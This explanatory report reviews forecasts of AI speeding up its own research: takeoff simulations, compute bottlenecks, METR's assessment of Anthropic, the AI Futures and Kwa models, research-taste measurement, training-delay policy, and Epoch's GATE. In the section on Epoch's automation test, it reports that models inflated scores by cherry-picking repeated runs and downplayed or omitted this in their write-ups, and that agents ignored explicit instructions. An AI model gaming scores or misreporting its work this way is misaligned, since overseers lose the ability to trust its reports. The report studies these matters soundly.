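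The table varies r while keeping the eightfold speed-up and the median p of 0.3. In the last column, the ceiling is at its median distance of 11 years of overall progress, or 88 software doublings.

| r at the start | Doubling time at first | First year's overall progress, no ceiling | First year's overall progress, with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15% longer each time | 1.6 years | 1.5 years |
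| 1 | constant | 4 years | 3.1 years |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter each time | infinite after 11 months | 4.4 years |
| 2.4 | 11% shorter each time | infinite after 3.3 months | 10.3 years |

The ceiling affects progress well before software reaches it, because r starts falling at once. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after about 15 doublings, and progress slows from then on. If r starts at 2.4, software doubles about every five hours at its fastest, which is hard to picture if each improvement has to go into a newly trained model. Davidson and Houlden ran a variant in which developers use some of their gains to shorten training runs, and this changed the probabilities by only a couple of percentage points.

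### What the simulations found

When Davidson and Houlden drew all four parameters at random, 57% of runs had at least three years of overall progress within one year, and 18% had at least ten. Within four months, the shares were 41% and 12%. Three years is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, or between the first ChatGPT and OpenAI's o3. In these runs, the progress would start from AI that already matches top human researchers.

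The one-year results depend little on the feedback loop. If r stays at 1 and there is no ceiling, the initial speed-up persists. Fitting three years of progress into one then requires a speed-up of 6, and fitting in ten years requires 20. In Davidson and Houlden's distribution, 60% of speed-ups exceed 6 and 17% exceed 20, almost the same as the published results, because the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out over a year. Feedback matters much more over short periods. With a constant speed-up, three years of progress would fit into four months in 21% of runs instead of 41%, and ten years would fit in none. The initial speed-up is therefore the first thing to question about the 57%, since it comes largely from asking a handful of researchers to imagine 900 times as much labour.

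Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and write that its exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". The model holds computing power constant, which probably makes its results too low. The results may be too high if AI companies have to spend a lot of computing power on generating training data, a need that past trends don't reflect. The model uses a trend in how much effort each software improvement takes, but doesn't describe how AI would make those improvements, so it cannot represent a new paradigm or the current one running out of improvements.

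The abrupt start is another simplification. In a second variant, AI's contribution builds up over five years before full automation. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changes, at 59%, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. This is probably because the variant starts further from the ceiling and with a higher r. Davidson and Houlden say their broad conclusion survives, though 32% is higher than the "somewhat unlikely" in their summary suggests.

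### Whether scarce computing power stops the loop

The Cobb-Douglas form lets labour raise research output without limit, however few experiments the company can run. Critics find that implausible. In 2025, Erdil and Barnett doubted that a software intelligence explosion would last more than about one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the reasoning from a post by Epoch AI. If labour and experiments are complements, meaning each is of limited use without the other, software progress can accelerate only until computing power runs short. Epoch conceded that nobody had a good estimate of how strongly the two complement each other in AI research, and argued from other industries, where complementarity is common.

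A difference of a few tenths in the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is enough to change the outcome. The table shows the effect of the 900-fold increase in labour when computing power is held fixed and the two inputs have equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research input after 900 times the labour | Most that any amount of labour can achieve |
|---|---|---|
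| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 4.5 times | 5 times |
| 0.8 | 8.2 times | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 16 times | 512 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 30 times | no limit |

At 0.7, the loop gets a modest, one-time boost and then stalls. At 0.9, there is still a limit in principle, but software could improve enormously before reaching it. Sceptics and enthusiasts can therefore both accept complementarity but expect very different futures.

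Existing data can't separate these cases. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using two versions of the CES formula. In the first, labour and computing power came out as substitutes, so abundant AI labour could largely make up for scarce chips. In the second, which measured computing power relative to the size of the largest training runs of the time, they came out as complements. The sample is small and comes from a period when people did the research, and the elasticity may change once labour is hundreds of times more plentiful.

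The second version reflects a disagreement about which experiments matter. If new ideas need testing at the scale of the largest models, growth in computing power hasn't let companies run more of the important experiments, because the largest models have grown too. Davidson and Houlden find this reassuring, because software kept improving quickly even though the number of such experiments stayed flat. Whitfill and Wu's estimate incorporates much the same observation but supports the sceptics.

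Davidson and Houlden add that work done after the main training run depends less on large experiments. Their survey evidence also suggests a weak bottleneck, since a 40% slowdown is mild for a loss of nine tenths of computing power. But spreading the same chips over 900 times as much labour cuts computing power per unit of labour 900-fold, compared with tenfold in the survey, and nobody interviewed has worked under such conditions.

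### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development comes from the eleven weeks METR spent at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to hold about fifteen interviews and examine internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens (the units in which developers measure AI use).

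The public case is based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had been rising by 15 points a year, and from October 2025 they rose by 29 points a year, according to a Korean-language summary, *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026). METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

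Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of public models alone would also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no other change of pace. Including unreleased internal models makes that explanation hard to defend.

The lower estimate for models from all developers, 1.4, weakens the case. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its own scores would be the better guide. AI may also help Anthropic more than it helps other companies. Every version of the estimate depends on tasks that a computer can grade, so progress on vaguer work may not have sped up as much.

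The cause of the acceleration is more disputed than its size. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain it. METR's guess that AI caused about 80% applies only to the current acceleration, and other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, which is separate from the computing power used to train the final model. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, using a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain (measured in logarithms), and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

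That argument shows what Anthropic had an incentive to do, but measuring what it did would settle the question. METR's contract included a check on how Anthropic allocated its computing power, but according to the Korean summary, Anthropic removed that check partway through. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That finding bears directly on the dispute over experiments, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers go faster.

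In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration by 15 July, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR thought the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration.

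A doubled pace is evidence that AI speeds up research, but not yet that r is above 1. AI that permanently doubled every researcher's productivity would also raise the pace even if r were below 1, though the gain would then fade. Estimating r would require a longer record of how the pace changes as software improves, adjusted for growth in computing power. METR's assessment found only one year of faster progress, during which Anthropic's computing power was also growing.

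### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up research labour by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works backwards through the same relationships that Davidson and Houlden use. Suppose software normally accounts for half of progress and growth in training compute for the other half. If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the total. If software's share is three quarters, it must improve about 2.3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

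Labour is only one input to software progress. In a Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights, doubling research output through labour alone takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times, which gives an initial labour speed-up of 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to about 10 for the present, because several months of faster progress have used up easy improvements and keeping the same pace now takes more labour. Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 from internal models.

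The dispute over bottlenecks also affects the squaring step. With an elasticity of 0.7 instead of 1, speeding up software by a factor of 2 to 3 takes between 5 and 26 times the labour. So someone who thinks computing power is a bottleneck must either believe that AI is helping researchers even more than Cotra thinks, or reject METR's attribution, as Tadepalli partly does. If researchers also had more computing power for experiments, AI would not need to have sped up labour so much.

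A tenfold speed-up is a strong claim. Cotra compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. That is more than giving each researcher a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even a fourfold speed-up in this sense very unlikely.

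Other evidence supports a substantial effect, but not a tenfold one. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put that figure into several standard economic models, all of which implied that researchers' effective output had more than doubled. The calculation assumes that each line is worth as much as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

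METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) has a cleaner design. METR randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This compares two models, so the speed-up over working without AI could be much larger. Four successive improvements of that size would give a more than tenfold speed-up. But the task had a single number to optimise, unlike much of research.

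These estimates also make Davidson and Houlden's starting assumptions outdated. Their lowest plausible estimate was that full automation would make software progress 2 times faster. If Cotra is right, partial automation has already done that. The slow end of their range now looks less likely, although the early gains also use up some of the easy improvements that their simulation leaves for later.

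### When AI does the research alone

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's test of how close AI is to doing AI research without human researchers. Epoch asked models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had not seen. That technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains an AI on lessons from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to come up with an idea, implement it, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

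Neither came close to matching the paper's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but the method slowed training, and at equal running time the figure was only 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from existing methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the ones that happened to score best. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its repeats out of its write-up entirely. A person would have to check everything such a system reported, which removes much of the benefit of delegating to it.

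GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch had finished the write-up. Both had probably seen the paper in training, but neither matched its result. Astra did best, partly reconstructing the published method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. So these models had trouble both inventing an idea and implementing one.

One paper is a small sample, and Epoch thinks models would have done far worse a year earlier. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar result from a different design, in which agents tried to answer the research questions of two unpublished studies. The agents handled the engineering, but the studies' original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. The agents also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how often to seek reviews.

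Epoch's result and METR's are compatible if AI mostly speeds up the parts of research that people can specify and check, while people still choose the direction and judge the results. Choosing and judging well is research taste, which some larger models include as a separate driver of progress. This division of labour would also limit the speed-up, as it does for coding. For Cotra's tenfold estimate to hold, either the work AI cannot help with must have taken up a tenth of people's time or less before AI, or AI must help people choose and judge even though it does both poorly alone.

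## Building a full model from automated coding to superintelligence

Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts at full automation, so its user has to guess how fast research speeds up at that point and how much of the easy progress is already used up. A model of the whole path calculates these values, because the equations that predict when coding will be automated also set the starting conditions for the later stages. But it needs many more parameters, most of which nobody has measured.

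### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

The forerunner is the Full Takeoff Model, which Davidson set out in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It builds on Cotra's biological anchors forecast, but in Davidson's model AI gradually takes over work before it reaches human level. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means switching to AI would be profitable and take less than a year of engineering and reorganisation.

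The model measures the distance between those two points in effective compute. Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much as 20% automation, though any factor between 10 and 100 million seemed plausible. The evidence was thin. Extrapolating from how human IQ varies with brain size suggested a factor of about 100, while the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggested about 100,000.

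At each time step, the model multiplies software efficiency, computation per dollar and the money spent on the largest training run to get effective compute, which determines what share of tasks AI can do. A larger share speeds up software research, hardware research and economic growth, which raises effective compute further. If AI does a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, so output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). With unlimited AI labour, the factor could be as high as 1/(1 − x)³ under Davidson's best guess. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by between two and eight.

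In the best-guess case, covering the distance would take about 12 years with human investment alone and about five with AI's help. When Davidson drew the parameters at random, the median was 2.9 years, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median is shorter than the best guess partly because the distance can't be large if human-level AI is easy to build.

Modelling the path also revealed a trade-off between a short takeoff and an early one. Davidson reports in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* that if the difficulty of full automation stays fixed, making the takeoff two years shorter delays its end by three years, so it starts five years later. This is because AI that can help with research arrives later, which slows progress before the takeoff.

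The model focuses on the period before full automation. Davidson thought superintelligence would follow less than a year later, mainly because AI would by then multiply software research effort more than tenfold.

### The AI Futures Model's milestones and stages

The AI Futures Project released its model in December 2025. Unlike Davidson's, it leaves out the economy and takes growth in computing power and human staff as given. But it models AI research in more detail and continues past full automation. It separates coding from research taste, which includes setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them.

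The table gives the model's milestones. Each definition imagines placing the AI in the present day, so the standard doesn't rise as companies improve.

| Milestone | What the AI must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Replace all of a leading company's coders, using 5% of its computing power, with no loss of speed compared with human coders working without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Match the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as skilled as the top researcher, which makes human researchers unnecessary |
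| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Exceed the top researcher by twice the gap between the top and the median researcher |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

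The last two rows are the least reliable because the model tracks skill at AI research and only very roughly converts it into general ability.

In the first stage, AI takes over coding. The modellers choose the time horizon they think an automated coder (AC) would need, then extrapolate METR's trend to estimate the effective compute required to reach it. Below that level, the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Automating more coding speeds up experiments, but extra coders working in parallel speed up the work only by about the square root of their number. Experiments also need computing power, and the model's median elasticity of substitution between coding and computing power is about 0.87, so extra coding eventually adds little without more computing power.

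The second stage runs from the AC to the SAR, as AI takes over research taste. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and the best in a thousand has 3.7, meaning they get 3.7 times as much value from the same experiments. AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations for each doubling of effective compute, and each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average of those who remain. Progress is therefore slow while AI is replacing only the weakest researchers, and it speeds up once everyone relies on AI's judgement.

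The third stage has no human researchers left, and the same equations continue until AI approaches a ceiling on how good it can get. By the table's definition, a SIAR's taste would be 3.7³, or about 51, times the median researcher's. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa has questioned whether someone nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas that much better. The AI Futures Project points to a survey of 12 people that fits the assumed pattern within the human range, but it advises treating the survey with great caution, and no survey of researchers can test the pattern beyond that range.

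### The taste-only singularity

The fastest takeoffs in the model usually involve a taste-only singularity. This occurs if, after full automation, improvements in taste would make each doubling of AI's uplift to software research take less time than the last, even without more coding or computing power.

Suppose taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute. With everything else fixed, research effort grows as S^m, where S is software efficiency, and the equation for software becomes

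dS/dt = k·S^(1 + m − β)

This is the basic growth equation with e = m − β. Progress accelerates if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, which is the condition r > 1 from the previous section, with r = m/β. Uplift doubles each time S has doubled 1/m times, so

next uplift doubling time = last uplift doubling time × 2^(β/m − 1)

In the median case with Eli Lifland's parameters, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315. The multiplier is then 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last and there is no taste-only singularity. If the first doubling took a year, five would take about 7.4 years. The group's earlier model, built for its *AI 2027* scenario, had a multiplier of about 0.7, so the same five doublings would take 2.8 years.

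Because the parameters are uncertain, Lifland's runs gave varied results. Successive doublings got faster in 38% of runs, and 17% were at least as fast as the *AI 2027* model. Runs without a taste-only singularity can still reach superintelligence, because computing power keeps growing and coding keeps improving. The step from an AC to ASI took less than a year in 26% of runs and less than three years in 43%.

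Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted these results. Lifland raised the chance that the step takes under three years to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Both moved their median date for the arrival of the AC later. Lifland went from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for data shortages and unknown mistakes in the model, and Kokotajlo went from 2029 to 2030. Both have since adopted earlier dates.

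### Why its dates were later than those of the AI 2027 model

Both models give a date for the superhuman coder, an older milestone stricter than the AC. An AI at this milestone can do the work of a coding staff 30 times as large and 30 times as fast as the company's own, with every member as good as the company's best coder. With Lifland's median parameters, the older model's date is January 2027 and the newer model's is December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes the five-year difference to four changes.

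| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| AI speeds up research less before it automates coding | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Software progress also depends on computing power for experiments | 1 year |

The largest change corrected an assumption the group had not realised it was making. In the older model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast, which ignores diminishing returns. In the newer model, with β at 0.315, permanently doubling research effort eventually makes software about nine times as efficient as it would have been, but its growth rate returns to its earlier level. The older model also overestimated AI uplift in the years before the superhuman coder, and a programming bug explained about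 half of that difference.

Only part of the first row reflects evidence about AI itself. Most of the delay came from rebuilding the model, so the older version's spread of results left out the largest source of error, no matter how many runs it included.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026, Kwa published an alternative with eight, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa spent about 15 hours on it. It has two equations:

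dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = σ(v·[ln(C·S) − ln E])

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI has automated. The first equation is again Jones's, with research effort made up of labour and computing power. People work only on tasks that AI can't do, so each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human labour as it did before automation. In the second equation, σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute.

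At 99% automation, 1/(1 − f) is 100, so people can put 100 times as much labour into each remaining task. Research output rises far less. If the labour exponent α is 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, output rises by a factor of 100^0.2, or about 2.5. Across the whole range, the factor is between about 1.6 and 5.

The median date for 99% automation is in the second half of 2032. By 2035, most runs have research output 300 to 3,000 times today's and software efficiency 1,000 to 10 million times today's. In Kwa's projection, computing power grows roughly a thousandfold between 2026 and 2035. With mid-range exponents, that growth alone multiplies research output by more than 100, so automation can't account for most of the increase in research output.

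A short calculation gets close to the median date without running the model. Kwa assumed that in January 2026 AI could already do between 25% and 50% of the tasks. At the midpoints of the ranges, getting from there to 99% takes about two million times as much effective compute. Software was improving fivefold a year and computing power was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. At that rate, the increase takes 5.7 years and ends in autumn 2031. The simulation finishes somewhat later, partly because it assumes that computing power grows more slowly after 2029.

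Three of the assumptions are deliberately conservative:

- Time horizons don't grow faster than exponentially. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, the parameter for this can move the AC from 2028 to 2049, and Kwa considers time horizons too poorly defined to settle it.
- AI never automates all the research, however capable it gets. The AI Futures Model's curve for coding passes 100% and would level off at 105%.
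- Extra AI work on automated tasks can't make up for scarce human work on the others.

The last of these matters more as automation nears completion. The table shows the largest factor by which automation can multiply labour, before diminishing returns, under each model's usual assumption about how well tasks substitute for one another.

| Share automated | Kwa's model | AI Futures Model | Full Takeoff Model |
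|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 90% | 10 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Kwa made one assumption that favours earlier dates, which was to combine labour and computing power using the Cobb-Douglas form. Lifland had avoided this form because it implies that infinite computing power would give infinitely fast progress. Kwa didn't find that very implausible, and argued that the choice hardly matters here because the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period.

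Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. This conclusion goes beyond what the model shows, because the model leaves out research taste, and at 99% automation people still do the hardest 1% of the work. The model's starting point is also out of date if Cotra is right that AI had sped up research labour tenfold by autumn 2026. In Kwa's equations, a tenfold speed-up corresponds to 90% automation, which the midpoint case doesn't reach until early 2029. Starting instead from 90% in November 2026, the same growth rate gives 99% in mid-2029.

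### When added detail helps

The larger model's 25 extra parameters make little difference to its forecast of when AI will do nearly all AI research. Kwa's smaller model gives similar dates, but the two models share many assumptions about computing power and software progress, so their agreement is only weak evidence for either. The smaller model can't be used to predict whether superintelligence would follow within months or decades, because that depends on how fast research taste improves beyond the human range.

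A detailed model can also reveal connections between stages. Users of the AI Futures Model found that a parameter governing time horizons, which should matter only before the AC, changed how long the takeoff lasted. At one setting, the AC arrived in January 2040 and ASI followed four years and two months later. Changing a different parameter to delay the AC to almost the same date gave a takeoff of the same length. The first parameter affected the takeoff mainly by changing when it started. A later takeoff takes longer because computing power is growing more slowly by then. In a model of the takeoff alone, the user would have to account for that slower growth themselves.

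Each added part also needs a number, and the model's forecast may depend heavily on it. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) modifies the AI Futures Model by splitting research taste in two. One part is judging which small experiments will still work at full scale. The other is judging whether a measured improvement has any real value, which is harder to supervise and therefore harder to train. If both improve by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, the model forecasts TED-AI in June 2027. If the second improves by only half a standard deviation, the forecast moves to February 2029.

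Splitting taste into separate skills is useful because treating it as one skill hides the assumption that all of it improves at the same rate. AI research that people can't score automatically gives some reason to doubt that assumption. But the figure of half a standard deviation is a guess, and it accounts for 20 months of delay.

### Measuring research taste

The AI Futures Project originally had to infer how fast taste improves from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. In October 2026, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly measured one part of taste, the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from them.

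Their test measures taste separately from coding skill. The AI being tested describes an experiment, a fixed coding agent carries it out, and the AI uses the results to plan the next one. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. If the best expert on a task needed 20 hours to reach a score and an AI needed 10, the AI has a compute multiplier of 2 on that task.

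Claude Opus 5.5 refused one of the test's eight tasks and had a multiplier of 2.3 on the other seven (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' multipliers had doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months since. On these tasks, AI had already overtaken the best of the recruited experts, whereas the original AI Futures Model, run with Kokotajlo's parameters, projected that AI would match the median company researcher's taste only in May 2030.

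Jaffe and Sherburn expressed the result relative to general capability so that they could use it in a forecast. The multiplier has recently doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, whereas Kokotajlo's August 2026 parameters implied a doubling about every 8 points. Substituting 4.6 into the AI Futures Model raised the share of runs with a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for ASI from mid-2030 to late 2028.

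The measurement is less decisive than that shift suggests. The 95% interval for the 4.6 figure is 3.1 to 8.8, which includes Kokotajlo's guess. The recent trend also covers less than a year. In that time AI has become much quicker at reaching good results on the test, but the final scores that models reach, regardless of how much computing power they use, have kept doubling about every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

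Jaffe and Sherburn call the forecasts naive extrapolations. The forecasts assume that the recent trend will continue, that it holds for research at far larger scale, and that skill at choosing which problems to work on, which the test doesn't measure, improves just as fast. The test also gives researchers a clear score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half. Because both fell by a similar proportion, this result doesn't suggest that taste on vaguer work is improving more slowly.

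None of the 540 classified AI submissions contained a newly invented component, which fits Epoch AI's finding that models struggled to devise a new training technique. But none of the human submissions did either, so the tasks may be too short to require invention. If so, they can't be used to measure how close AI is to inventing new components.

### Estimating the effect of a training delay

A full model can also help evaluate policy proposals by simulating the same future with and without a rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's head, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland's (2026) *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published the following day, gave the AI Futures Project's estimate that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a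 median of two to three days.

The estimate is low mainly because research continues during the delay. Staff keep running smaller experiments and improving algorithms with the help of existing models, and the run that starts in January can use what they have learned. They lose only a few weeks of help from a somewhat better model.

Rules that restrict the research itself have larger effects. Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) independently ran the AI Futures Project's takeoff model on Amodei's proposal. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimated the effect of capping the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

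| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | SAR: about 2 weeks; TED-AI: about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | ASI: 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | SAR: about 2 months; TED-AI: 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | ASI: 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
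| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion: about a year | Larsen and Dean |

A waiting period delays later milestones by more than its own length because it applies again with each new model, and slower research at one step leaves less to build on at the next. Lifland's figures for the longer wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even so, the delay is only a few months, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo favour combining a compute cap with a waiting period, because the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period has more effect in the long run.

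Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with Lifland's estimate, because a six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead while hardly changing when dangerous AI first exists. The estimate leaves out the delay's main purpose, which was to give Anthropic time to improve its security and the alignment of its models.

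The figure of two to three days is a median, and Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low. The error would be larger if companies learn things from their biggest training runs that they can't learn from smaller experiments, because postponing a run would then also postpone the research that depends on it. Davidson and Houlden also disagree with their critics about how much research depends on the biggest runs, and the question is unresolved.

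## Adding the economy

The AI Futures Model takes growth in computing power as given, but that growth has to be paid for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a loop that such models leave out, in which higher economic output finances more computing power and data collection. This may relieve the shortages that would otherwise stop AI from speeding up its own development. Economists who model this loop disagree widely about its strength. Some expect AI to add a few per cent to output over several decades, while others think it could cause "explosive" growth, which usually means world output rising by more than 30% a year, compared with a recent average of about 3%.

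### One dollar's route through GATE

Epoch AI released GATE, its integrated assessment model, in March 2025. The model divides each year's world output among consumption, AI hardware, research on better hardware, research on better software, and ordinary capital such as buildings (*GATE*, 2025).

In the AI development module, a dollar spent on hardware at the start of the simulation buys enough chips for 10¹⁸ operations a year. That price holds only for small purchases, because chip factories take years to build. At the default settings, chips cost 3.75 times the usual price when buyers add half the existing stock in one year, and ten times when they double it. About 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

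A dollar spent on research makes later dollars go further. Software efficiency S follows a version of Jones's equation, with research spending I in place of the number of researchers:

(dS/dt)/S = θ·I^λ·S^(−φ)

The exponent φ plays the same role as β in the earlier equations, and θ sets the pace of progress. Hardware efficiency has an equation of the same form. By default λ is 0.14 for both, so doubling a research budget speeds up progress by only about 10%. Better software makes every installed chip more effective, while better hardware improves only new purchases. Both kinds of progress slow down as they approach a ceiling.

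Chips multiplied by software efficiency give effective compute, which goes to the automation module. The share spent on training determines which tasks AI can do at all. Let T be the training compute needed to automate every task, and G the gap, in orders of magnitude, between the point where automation takes off and T. Between those two points, the share of tasks that AI can do is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀)·[1 − log₁₀(T/C)/G]

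where C is the effective compute behind the largest model and f₀ is the share automated at the start. If G is 4, which was Davidson's best guess in the Full Takeoff Model, every tenfold increase in C automates another quarter of the tasks that AI couldn't do at first. Letting a model run for longer can replace some training. By default, 100 times as much computation per task is worth 10 times as much training.

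The rest of the effective compute runs "digital workers". Matching one person takes 10¹⁵ operations a year on the easiest task and 10²⁴ on the hardest. The original dollar's worth of chips can do the work of a thousand people on the easiest task, but only a millionth of one person's work on the hardest. Halfway along the scale, a digital worker needs about $32 of chips. Average pay worldwide is roughly $14,000 a year, so for most tasks the chips cost far less than a person's pay once a trained model can do the work.

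The third module turns all this work into output:

Y = A·W^0.65·K^0.35

W = [∫₀¹ (Lᵢ + Nᵢ)^ρ di]^(1/ρ)

Y is world output, K is ordinary capital and A is the general level of technology, which GATE holds constant. W combines the work done on every task, where Lᵢ is the number of people on task i and Nᵢ is the number of digital workers on it. The default ρ is −0.65, equivalent to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.61 between tasks, so extra work on one task only partly makes up for a shortage of work on another. Some of the extra output becomes next year's investment, and the loop repeats.

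### Who decides, and what happens to displaced workers

An imaginary social planner makes every investment decision in GATE. The planner knows how automation will unfold and chooses the investments that give a representative household the most valuable stream of consumption, discounting future consumption at 5% a year. Epoch chose this set-up to avoid guessing how competitive the AI industry will be. As a result, GATE has no wages, prices or interest rates. It also has no inequality, since one household represents everyone.

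The user chooses between two extreme assumptions about people whose tasks AI takes over. By default, these people move at once to the tasks that AI can't yet do. In the alternative, they never find other work. Suppose AI has automated half of all tasks and supplies unlimited digital workers for them, while ordinary capital stays fixed. In the equations above, output then rises 3.1-fold if people move and twofold if they don't.

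### GATE's results

Epoch AI's announcement of its *GATE* model (2025) lists three main results. Investment in computing power may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. Even with modest returns to research, the world can build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. While automation is under way, the economy grows 2 to 20 times as fast as its usual 3% a year.

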